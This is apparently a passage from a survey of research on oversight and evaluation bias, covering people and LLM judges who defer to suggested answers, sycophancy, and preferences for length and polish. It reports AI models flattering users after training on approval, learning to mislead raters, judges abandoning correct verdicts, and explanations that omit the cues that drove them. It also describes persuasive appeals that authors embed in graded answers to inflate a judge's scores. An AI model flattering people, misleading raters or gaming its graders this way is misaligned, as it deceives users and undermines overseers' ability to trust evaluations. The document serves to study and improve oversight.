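A wrong answer can contain mostly true claims. Suppose every right answer makes five true claims, and every wrong one makes four true claims and one false one. A rater who is 75% confident in the AI checks three of the claims at random and finds that all three are true. This is certain to happen if the AI is right and has a 40% chance of happening if it is wrong, so the odds that the AI is right rise from 3:1 to 7.5:1, which is a probability of 88%. The rater has reasoned correctly and is now more confident in what may be a wrong answer.

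However, the rater will find the false claim in the other 60% of wrong answers and reject them, so the rater's average confidence in wrong answers falls from 75% to 35%. In general, people who judge the strength of evidence correctly should, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers as they learn more. Participants in the second study gained confidence on average, so incomplete checking can't fully explain their behavior. Either they also gave too much weight to what they found, or the available evidence on those wrong answers was unusually misleading.

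Participants' own explanations support the idea that they overrated their evidence. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version of the paper from the AI conference AAAI, reports that many participants became more confident because their research had not contradicted the AI. One reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer" and concluded that the AI was right. But a short search on an obscure point of law may find no contradiction even if the AI is wrong. Another participant gave up on understanding the question and had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided", since the AI was usually correct. This participant deferred to the AI, which doesn't require any bias in reading the evidence. The researchers chose these quotations as clear examples, so the quotations don't show how common each kind of reasoning was.

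Misleading evidence is harder to rule out as an explanation. Everyone saw the same 12 wrong answers, and responses varied much more from question to question than from person to person. If online sources supported the wrong answer on a few of those questions, average confidence could rise without any confirmation bias. To test this, the researchers would need to track the confidence of people who research the same 12 questions without seeing the AI's answer.

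The guides probably didn't help because they were weak. Experts read the guides for the 12 wrong answers and judged that only 28 of the 72 suggested questions (39%) would lead a non-expert in a helpful direction. Even among the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, only about half met that standard. But the group without guides also became more confident in wrong answers, so poor guides can't have caused that.

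Limited time probably contributed, because 20 minutes is not long to learn enough surgery or evidence law to overrule a fluent explanation. Participants in the second wave could take longer, but few did. If they stopped because they felt sure, their misplaced confidence also ended the search that might have corrected it.

### Ten people without the AI

The 2025 paper also describes ten people who researched the same 48 questions with no AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as the two main groups. This is weak evidence that the AI's answers made no difference, because the researchers did not assign people to this group at random, and with only ten members its true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 82%.

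The spread of scores is more informative. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points in this group and 4 in the group that saw the AI's answers without guides. Someone who always accepted the AI's answer would have scored exactly 75%, so if most people usually followed the AI, we would expect their scores to cluster narrowly around that figure.

Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers. Two others scored only 50% and 58%. This may mean that the AI's answers help weak researchers and hold back strong ones. The group is too small to establish this, but the possibility matters to a developer who selects the best raters and then shows them the model's answer.

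### What changed between the two versions

The AAAI version presents the evidence more cautiously. It reduces the first study to a short preliminary experiment and omits both the group of ten and the finding that two-sided arguments helped when the AI was wrong. It instead includes the participants' explanations and a fuller account of the guides' quality.

The newer version also draws narrower conclusions. Recchia and colleagues now say that their results provide little evidence about how promising scalable oversight is in general, because they tested only simple protocols. They add that the bias may be weaker with better protocols or expert judges. The main result has not changed, and it has the same limits in both versions, since GPT-4 is an old model and most participants were laypeople in these fields.

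### Deferring only when you don't know

Both versions reanalyse an influential 2022 experiment in which Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that people succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. If so, non-experts could catch a model's errors, which would be encouraging for oversight.

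Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and looked at the conversations about MMLU, a set of exam-style questions on factual knowledge. People sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a correct answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People did best when they didn't consult the model, which suggests they answered the questions they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

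Such a strategy can beat both partners without anyone catching an error. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right on 60% of questions, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they score

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 72%

If a later model knows everything the person knows, the person adds nothing. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, few participants could answer the questions unaided, and their advantage over the model disappeared.

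The reanalysis does not show that long conversations cause mistakes, since people probably ask more about questions they find hard. It also doesn't explain half of the original result, in which Bowman and colleagues found a similar advantage on questions about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. Knowing the answer in advance could hardly have helped with these questions, and for them Recchia and colleagues found no link between accuracy and conversation length.

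### A false note to a judge that can check

An LLM judge can also begin with an expected answer, for example if a developer leaves an earlier reviewer's verdict in its prompt. In their November 2026 paper, Brown and colleagues tested whether judges with access to the evidence would ignore a false verdict. These were the tool-using judges described earlier, which could run code, query databases, open files or search the web. They assessed AI agents' work on tasks from five datasets, such as fixing software bugs, reorganising files and checking claims online. Automatic checks supplied the correct verdicts.

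Each judge assessed about 980 items, first without a note and then with the claim that an expert had reached the opposite verdict.

| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 65% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 42% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 46% | 67.8% |
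| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 33% | 75.1% |

The abstract's "up to 40%" corresponds to Claude Opus 4.7 reversing 287 of 747 correct verdicts. The paper calls this model Opus 4.6 in two places, but it is Opus 4.7 in the method and the results tables. On single datasets, the harmful flip rate ranged from 3% for Sonnet on software bugs to 77% for Qwen on database tasks, though the 77% is based on only 47 items. All four models are at least a generation behind the best models of December 2026.

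Opus was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with it, so being good at judging did not make it less susceptible. Sonnet's accuracy hardly changed, but only because 81 corrections offset 78 new errors. Its low flip rate may also be partly due to self-preference, since Sonnet 4.6 had produced the work being judged in two of the five datasets. On the other three, the note overturned 21% of Sonnet's correct verdicts and 40% of Opus's.

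Some verdicts would have changed on a second assessment even without a note. Taking majority verdicts limited this noise, but Brown and colleagues did not subtract what remained. The remaining noise can't explain the results for Opus, but it might account for part of the effect of a much weaker note, in which the reviewer admitted to having "only skimmed this quickly" and thought that the agent might not have finished. That note overturned 8% of correct verdicts, while the expert's note overturned 26% in the same comparison.

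### What makes a note persuasive

Brown and colleagues then varied the note for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave the model failed attempts at tasks and a list of seven or nine types of error, and asked which types were present. The note mentioned every type on the list. They measured the effect by taking the types that Sonnet did not mark as present without the note and calculating the share that it marked after reading the note. An effect of 100% would mean that Sonnet accepted the note completely.

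| What varied | Effect of each version |
|---|---|
| Claim or request | States that the errors are present: 46% to 65%; asks the judge to check for them: 22% to 24% |
| Source | Domain expert: 80%; reviewer: 69%; no source: 62%; automated checker: 54%; earlier LLM judge: 38% |
| Certainty | "Definitely": 62%; "likely": 41%; "appearing to": 35%; "possibly": 22% |
| Place in the prompt | Judge's instructions: 77%; final user message: 66%; a message within the agent's record: 43% |

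A developer who needs to pass on an earlier review could therefore reduce its influence by presenting its findings as things to check. Sonnet responded about as much to one copy of the note in the agent's record as to 25.

In four of the five datasets, judges were more likely to reject good work after a negative note than to approve bad work after a positive one. On database tasks, for example, negative notes overturned 61% of correct verdicts and positive notes 34%. The exception was software bugs, where the figures were 21% and 36%. Brown and colleagues suggest that judges were harder to persuade to fail this work because the agent's own tests had passed.

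### Where the judges go wrong

To find out why verdicts changed, Brown and colleagues had three language models compare each judge's investigation with and without the note. The models sorted harmful flips into three types:

- **Over-trust:** the judge investigates much as before, reaches the right conclusion, and then reverses it to match the note.
- **Hallucination:** the judge invents evidence or a requirement that supports the note.
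- **Under-investigation:** the judge searches less well than before and stops when it finds something that fits the note.

Over-trust accounted for 75% of the harmful flips by Opus and 67% of those by Sonnet. In one case, a judge confirmed that an agent had correctly copied all 200 customer records into a database, but then failed the agent, explaining, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." Harmful flips by the two open-weight judges, GPT-OSS and Qwen, were spread more evenly across all three types.

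In one example of under-investigation, an agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but had made up a 12-row table instead. When the judge had no note, it counted the rows in the real tables and discovered the problem. When a note praised the work, the judge looked no further than the 12-row table and gave the agent 95% for completeness.

Three people also classified 97 of the harmful flips without seeing the models' labels. By majority vote, they attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to hallucination. The models agreed with them on 74% of the cases but labelled 26 as hallucination, compared with the people's 9. The finding that over-trust is the most common type is therefore fairly secure, but the published share for hallucination is probably too high.

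Brown and colleagues also found that the Claude judges were more likely to reverse a correct verdict when they took more steps to investigate, though the correlations were modest (0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet). The correlations were negative for the open-weight judges (−0.27 for GPT-OSS and −0.12 for Qwen), which makes sense if those judges often fail by stopping too early. The positive correlations may arise because difficult cases take more steps and also leave more room for doubt, much as hard exam questions led people into longer conversations. The researchers did not control how long the judges worked, so the results do not show that investigation makes a judge more biased.

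### Warning the judge

The one-line warning against deferring to earlier reviews worked best of the four remedies, cutting Sonnet's harmful flips from 18% to 5% and its helpful ones from 30% to 12%. A longer set of instructions, based on the judge's past mistakes, cut harmful flips to 8%. Making the judge cite evidence for each requirement cut them only to 16%, as did a second check of every failing verdict. It is unclear why the starting rate was 18% here, when the counts for Sonnet across all five datasets give 11%.

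The loss of helpful flips matters less than it may seem. For a judge that is right 75% of the time, the net effect of a contradictory note on accuracy is

- without the warning: 0.25 × 30 − 0.75 × 18 = −6 points
- with the warning: 0.25 × 12 − 0.75 × 5 = −0.75 points

However, some helpful flips are worth keeping, because about a third of those in the main experiment came from better investigation. In one, an agent had claimed that a film was on a director's list of favourites, and the website with the list was blocked. The judge assumed the claim was true when it had no note, but with the note it found an archived copy of the page and saw that the film wasn't on the list. The other two thirds came from a new reading of the same evidence or from following a note that happened to be right. Brown and colleagues wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it may work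 less well against other cues.

### One bias or two?

In both sets of experiments, judges moved toward a suggested answer even though they could check it. Participants in the second human study never found out that the AI was mistaken, so they seem to have gone wrong mainly while gathering and assessing evidence. The Claude judges usually found the right answer and then gave it up. That looks more like deference to authority than biased search, although Brown and colleagues call it confirmation bias.

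The difference is less clear than their labels suggest, because "over-trust" also covers cases in which the judge reinterprets evidence. In one case, an agent described a museum's Chinese fiddle as a huqin, while the museum called it an erhu, which is a type of huqin. The judge accepted the description as close enough without the note, but when given the note it treated the mismatch as an error and failed the agent. This is confirmation bias in interpretation, and Brown and colleagues don't report how much of the over-trust was of this kind. The strong effect of an expert source could come from either deference or confirmation bias, because a credible source gives a judge more reason to defer and also creates a stronger expectation.

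A better test would let the judge investigate and write down its findings before it sees the note. If the note still changed its verdict, a biased search could not be the cause. The same procedure with people would show how much of their error comes from knowing the AI's answer while they research.

A developer could reduce this bias in an LLM judge by hiding an earlier verdict until the judge has recorded its own, or by deleting the earlier verdict. Hiding the answer works less well for a human evaluator who can already guess it, as in implicit consultancy. That evaluator needs help looking for evidence on the other side. Presenting arguments for both answers might help, but the only support for this in these studies is one unplanned comparison on questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong.

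## Sycophancy: raters who reward agreement and LLM judges who yield

Sycophancy means favouring what a person believes or wants to hear over what is true. Researchers use the word for three different things:

- **Approval of agreement:** a rater scores an answer higher because it matches the rater's own view. This is a judging bias in people.
- **Learned agreement:** a model tells users what they want to hear, often because training rewarded it for doing so. This is a fault in the model being judged.
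- **Yielding:** an LLM judge changes its verdict because the prompt contains someone's opinion, an objection, or a claim about who wrote the answer. This is a judging bias in models.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) uses "sycophancy" only for agreement with a claim that called for correction or doubt, because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault.

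### Do raters reward agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether crowd workers favoured answers that agreed with the user. They used 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowd workers had picked the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then predicted the workers' choices with a formula like P(choose A) = σ(d + βx), with a separate β for each feature.

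Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer the workers chose. The effect was small, since no feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points (a β of about 0.24 for two otherwise equal answers). Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. Crowd workers chose between a reply that corrected the user and a persuasive one that agreed. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so the result shows that a persuasive falsehood can fool raters, not that raters like agreement with their own views.

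Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta re-examined the question in October 2026 using three datasets. An LLM grader scored how much each answer agreed with the user and judged whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the one that agreed more with the user, minus how often it was the one that agreed less, in percentage points.

| Dataset and who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested moral claims | Invalid moral claims |
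|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: crowd workers choosing as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena: real users comparing two models | +8.6 | +14.2 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment: annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and mostly appears where agreement is appropriate. This fits Community Alignment but not Chatbot Arena, where the preference is stronger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. Chatbot Arena is also the dataset where voters judge responses to their own claims. People may reward agreement most when the answer is about their own conduct or opinions.

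The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions. The gaps are also only correlations, because nobody rewrote an answer to make it more agreeable without changing anything else. The agreeable answers may therefore have been better in other ways.

### How approval enters training

A small preference can have a large effect once a developer selects on it. Sharma and colleagues tested this with the reward model used to train Claude 2. For 95% of the misconceptions tested, the model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

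They then prompted a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 replies to each misconception, and kept the reply that the reward model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the kept replies were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal scorer that always ranked truthful replies first. A truthful reply was therefore available for about three quarters of these misconceptions, but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher in two thirds of those cases.

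Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and some forms of sycophancy increased during that stage, so approval is not the only cause of learned agreement.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released on 25 April 2025, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

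OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI released the model. The decision therefore relied partly on user approval, which had also helped to train the model.

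OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report how much the thumbs ratings contributed on their own. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

An LLM judge can also reward agreement without any human rater involved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on verdicts from judges whose scoring guides emphasised values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the guides played those values down. They had picked 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect. Values chosen at random sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it, so the experiment doesn't show that LLM judges usually encourage inappropriate agreement.

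### Convincing without being correct

A rater with no opinion on a question may still reward a wrong answer because it is convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that ordinary training on human feedback makes this more common. In 150 hours of tests, people judged a model's answers from before and after such training. They accepted wrong answers from the model after training at a rate that was 24% higher on reading-comprehension questions and 18% higher on programming tasks.

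These figures are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code which, they argue, made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. They also describe a weakness in the programming task, where training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for a problem.

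A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* reports that Wen, one of the original researchers, defends the set-up as realistic. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the experiments, so they have not refuted the others. They also accept the general argument that rewarding human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. There is no reliable measurement of how much models learn to mislead people in ordinary training.

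### What hiding the rater's opinion removes

A model can tailor its answer to a rater's opinion only if it can see or guess that opinion. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) shows that models adjust their answers depending on whom they are addressing. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged online posts about who was in the wrong in a dispute. They were more critical when they evaluated a post independently than when they replied to its author. In the replies, they often softened or withheld the criticism.

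Removing the rater's stated opinion may not be enough to get a model's independent view, so developers should also remove the rater's profile and chat history. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also raised it, even when that person was not the user.

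Some simple arithmetic shows what hiding opinions can achieve. Suppose raters add b points to an answer that shares their view. A model that can see each rater's view gains b every time it agrees. If it can't see their views, it can only guess the more common one. When a share p of raters hold that view, the average advantage of taking that side is

pb − (1 − p)b = (2p − 1)b

Hiding raters' opinions cuts the model's gain from agreeing with them to a fifth if they are split 60 to 40, but makes no difference if they all hold the same misconception.

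The protocols differ in how much they let the AI see:

- **Rater assistance** hides the rater's opinion if the AI writes its evidence before the rater says anything. A chat assistant will usually learn the opinion from the rater's questions.
- **Open consultancy** leaves the most room for sycophancy, because the AI chooses which answer to defend and can choose the one the judge already believes.
- **Debate and ordinary consultancy** assign the AI its answer, so it can't simply agree with the judge. It can still choose arguments that appeal to the judge's opinions.
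- **Hybridization** gives the AI rater no opinion to cater to, as long as it judges without seeing the human verdict.

These points follow from the design of each protocol, and experiments have not yet compared the protocols. None of them stops raters from approving of answers that match their own views. To prevent this, a developer needs raters with no stake in the claim, or a group of raters who disagree about it.

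### LLM judges and a user's objection

Yielding is easiest to see when a user objects to a model's answer. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) compares this situation with ordinary judging in eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Each model answered multiple-choice questions, and Kim and Khashabi paired each answer with a conflicting one from another model. They then either showed the model both answers side by side and asked which was more accurate, or presented the conflicting answer as a user's objection.

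The table gives averages across the eight models. The two columns on the right correspond to the harmful and helpful flip rates.

| How the model saw the other answer | Switched to it | Correct answers overturned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with full reasoning | 43.6% | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| As an objection with full reasoning | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| As an objection giving only the answer, with a formal request to assess it | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% |
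| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 53.8% | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| "The answer should be C." | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% |

For every model except GPT-4o mini, the same reasoning was more persuasive when presented as an objection than when shown side by side with the original answer. A flat assertion with no reasoning was the most persuasive. Kim and Khashabi attribute this to its casual, confident tone, but the formal objections also included an instruction to weigh the new answer against the earlier analysis, and the flat assertion did not. "The answer should be C" could reasonably be read as an instruction or an official correction.

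About half of the models' original answers were wrong, and in those cases the objection always gave the right answer. This made yielding look more useful than it would be for a good judge. If a judge is right 75% of the time, the same flip rates would change its accuracy by

- side by side: 0.25 × 55.7 − 0.75 × 31.1 ≈ −9 points
- flat assertion: 0.25 × 92.9 − 0.75 × 75.7 ≈ −34 points

Kim and Khashabi suggest showing an LLM judge a disputed answer and the competing answer side by side in a new session. This would help developers who let people, or the models being graded, appeal the judge's verdict. On these figures, the judge would yield less often, but would still yield sometimes.

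### Appeals inside the answer

An author can also put the pressure in the text the judge is grading. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, added persuasive sentences to maths solutions that contained deliberate errors. The additions included a claim that 93% of people agreed with the solution, a claim that an expert had checked it, flattery of the judge, and appeals for sympathy. Fourteen LLM judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5.

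Hwang and colleagues counted how often each appeal raised a judge's average score on a set of problems, using four of the judges and six sets, for a total of 24 cases per appeal.

| Appeal | Cases in which the score rose | Average rise in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| The author's effort deserves a fair return | 23 of 24 | 2.3% |
| The judge has approved such reasoning before | 22 of 24 | 3.6% |
| The solution fits the judge's role and values | 20 of 24 | 2.3% |
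| An expert has checked it | 18 of 24 | 2.5% |
| Flattery | 16 of 24 | 1.2% |
| Most people agree | 11 of 24 | 1.4% |
| Pity | 7 of 24 | 0.9% |

Any increase counted, however small, so an appeal with no effect would succeed in about 12 cases by chance. The claim about majority opinion therefore had no clear effect, and the appeal to pity may have lowered scores. The other averages leave out the cases where the score fell, so they overstate the appeals' effect. Even the largest is only about 0.13 points on a score of 3.6. A shift that small rarely matters for a single grade, but a model in training could gain it on every answer. Combining several appeals increased the effect, and warnings in the prompt only partly reduced it.

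The weak result for majority opinion fits the October 2026 tests, in which a claimed majority had little effect on current LLM judges. Such claims swayed ChatGPT far more in 2023, when they appeared in the judge's own prompt. The difference may be due to both the newer models and where the claim appeared.

### Who supposedly wrote it

Source labels strongly affect people's judgments. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no labels.

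People rated the fallacious comments 2.40 on average without a label and 2.53 when the label named an AI as the author. The average was 3.35 with the label "written by human" and 3.37 when the label named a human with AI assistance. People rated sound comments similarly under every label. Those who believed that a human had written the comments also finished sooner, so they may have checked the reasoning less carefully.

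GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments, and the label made no clear difference to their ratings, so an LLM judge would not share the raters' bias on this task. This may not hold for other kinds of judgement. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people and LLM judges both trusted identical content more when its label named a human author.

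*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) found that false labels about who wrote a text swayed two LLM judges. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories, all written by people. The researchers labelled the texts in each pair, then swapped the labels. The judges favoured texts labelled as human-written over those attributed to an LLM, and those attributed to an LLM over those from an unknown source. GPT-4o favoured texts attributed to an expert most.

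Parts of this ranking rest on little evidence. Swapping the labels "human" and "LLM" on the stories changed the share of verdicts for the first story by 16 percentage points with GPT-4o and 22 with Gemini. But the preference for an LLM over an unknown source was only 4 or 5 points, which is a handful of verdicts. The researchers tested the expert label only with GPT-4o on the everyday questions, and only against an unknown source. In that test, the expert label shifted its verdicts by 18 points, compared with 7 for "human".

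Evidence on a wider halo effect, in which one impressive trait affects unrelated judgements, is weaker still. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) ran single invented cases about ten times per model, and some figures in the paper's text do not match those in its tables.

### Explanations that leave out the cue

Neither judge in *The Silent Judge* ever gave a label as a reason for its choice. Both wrote about clarity or completeness instead. This omission proves little when the shift is small, because a label that changed 4 verdicts in 100 need not appear in the other 96 explanations. It is stronger evidence in the case of dates, where labelling one answer as written in 2025 and the other in 1950 shifted GPT-4o's choices on the everyday questions by 30 points, yet its explanations never mentioned the dates.

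A judge that mentions a cue may still follow it. *The Judge Who Never Admits* extended the test to six judges from 2025 or earlier, which mentioned source labels in at most 2% of their explanations. On the everyday questions, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the dates in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3-235B in 57%, but swapping the dates still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points.

Explanations can also change when the verdict does not. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, May 2026) uses the term "rationalization" for an explanation that follows a cue instead of the evidence. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two paraphrases of the same summary, one falsely labelled as the work of an LLM and the other as the work of an older summarising method.

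Even when a judge reached the same verdict as it had without labels, its explanation differed greatly, scoring about 0.75 to 0.81 on a difference scale from 0 to 1. This is weak evidence of rationalization, because any change to a prompt can alter a model's wording. A better measure is the share of the explanations that echoed the label, which was about 43% for Mistral 7B, 25% to 35% for Llama 3.1 8B, and at most 10% for the other three.

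The false labels hardly moved verdicts toward the summary the labels favoured. But when the researchers revealed the true labels, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. They may have treated the correction as a sign that their first verdict was wrong, much as models do when a user objects.

Tapwal and colleagues also tested a procedure in which the judge quotes evidence on each criterion, can't edit those notes afterwards, and scores the summaries from the notes alone. This cut the changes after the reveal to between 5% and 22%. Part of that stability probably came from ties, because judges called 82% to 94% of the equivalent pairs equal under this procedure and almost never did so otherwise. They report no confidence intervals, and nobody has shown that the procedure works as well on larger models.

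### Can a judge without a stake be sycophantic?

People and LLM judges can both shift their judgments toward a stated opinion or the view of a respected source, so their errors sometimes point in the same direction. But human raters may also reward agreement because the opinion is their own. For example, a Chatbot Arena user who has described a quarrel with a friend may dislike an answer that blames the user. An LLM judge reading the same exchange has no friendship or reputation to protect, and the opinion is someone else's. When it yields, it looks more like a rater deferring to an adviser than one who enjoys hearing their own view repeated.

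An LLM judge can act as if it had a stake. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to choose 20 story elements from a list of 200. The models then scored each other's selections and their own from 1 to 7. They wrote no story, so they could not recognise their own selections by style.

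The researchers matched selections that each judge had scored about equally and labelled them, sometimes falsely. Selections labelled "your own selection" averaged 4.9, and those attributed to "another language model" averaged 4.5. All ten judges showed this gap, regardless of who had really made the selection. In the experiment by Hwang and colleagues, the appeal that raised scores most was also about the judge itself, a claim that it had approved similar reasoning before.

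A strong model might have good reason to expect its own selection to be better than another model's, but that can't justify the preference in all ten models. The models may have learned the pattern from text in which people favour their own work. Chae and colleagues tested whether a judge favours its own work, not whether it favours answers that share its opinions. To test the latter in LLMs or people, an experimenter could ask a judge for its view on a disputed question, attribute that view either to the judge or to a stranger, and see whether the attribution changes how the judge scores answers that share the view.

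An LLM judge has no stake in being agreed with, but this gives developers limited protection because the judge can still pass on the preferences of people who do. The reward model for Claude 2 learned partly from raters' choices, and it sometimes scored agreeable responses above truthful ones. A judge told to value supportiveness can also reward agreement on the user's behalf. In both cases, the model trained on these rewards learns to agree.

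## Preference for length, jargon and polish

A model's answer can also win approval by being longer or better presented. Verbosity bias is a preference for the longer answer when the extra length adds no quality. Judges can have similar preferences for technical wording, lists, bold headings or a confident tone.

Like extra length, these features can accompany real quality. A numbered list, for instance, may be the clearest way to give a recipe.

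### Separating length from content

The weak point of a padding test such as CALM's is that the language model padding an answer may also make it clearer or add a new fact. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by having a model pad the answer, then rewrite the padded version into a plain one. The judge compared the two rewrites, so any general effect of rewriting applied to both.

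Researchers can instead use answers whose correctness they know. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) pairs correct short answers with wrong long ones, and the reverse. In its hardest cases, the correct answer is only a final result and the wrong one is a long chain of reasoning from a strong model. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures the bias as

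length bias = accuracy when the right answer is longer − accuracy when it is shorter

A judge that is 80% accurate when the correct answer is the longer one and 60% accurate when it is the shorter one has a length bias of 20 points. If both sets of pairs are equally hard, β is about 0.49 in the formula P(choose A) = σ(d + βx). The sets may not be equally hard, since questions with short correct answers can differ from the rest in other ways.

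A regression on people's existing votes between unedited answers can estimate how well length predicts the winner, after accounting for which models wrote the answers. This method can use large collections of votes, but it can't separate padding from useful detail.

### What people prefer

In ordinary use, people tend to vote for longer answers. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users of the company's chat application compared answers from two unnamed models and voted between them. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word.) Users also favoured richer formatting and answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a longer wait with more careful thought.

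In a controlled study, however, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people mildly disliked five features overall: padding, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority choice counted. The correlation between a feature and people's choices averaged −0.12. Lists were an exception, which people liked about as much as reward models did.

The two results are compatible if voters mostly reward the content that usually comes with length. But the studies used different people, questions and models, so comparing them doesn't show whether voters do this. Neither study varied how confident the answers sounded.

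There is little evidence on whether expertise protects raters from these biases, and even less on the effect of time limits. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and LLMs compare deliberately flawed answers, and found that answers with factual errors were rated too favorably. General education doesn't seem to remove the preference for length, since 89% of Scale AI's users had a college degree, though a degree in one subject is little help in checking an answer about another.

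The formula does predict that length matters more when raters lack expertise. Suppose an expert would pick the better of two equally long answers 90% of the time, and a layperson 60%. If the worse answer is longer and β is 0.5 for both people, the expert's accuracy falls by about 5 points, to 85%, and the layperson's by about 12, to 48%. A tight deadline should have a similar effect if it stops raters from checking the content.

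### Length control on AlpacaEval

In 2023, developers began to rely on GPT-4 to judge open-ended answers. On MT-Bench, an early benchmark that used LLM judges, its verdicts agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that LLM judges often achieved such agreement partly by relying on superficial features such as length and lists. Around the same time, Singhal and colleagues found that reward models scored longer answers higher and that training on those scores made models more verbose.

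AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed set of GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. Its developers at first did not control for length, because people had shown a similar bias toward longer answers in the data they analysed. They changed their minds when it became clear that models could climb the leaderboard by writing more.

Dubois and colleagues fit a regression to the judge's verdicts on each model. In simplified notation, it is

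P(model wins) = σ(m + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + h)

where m is the model's strength relative to the fixed answers, Δ is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and h adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. The coefficient φ measures how much length helps this model. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for every instruction, and average the results.

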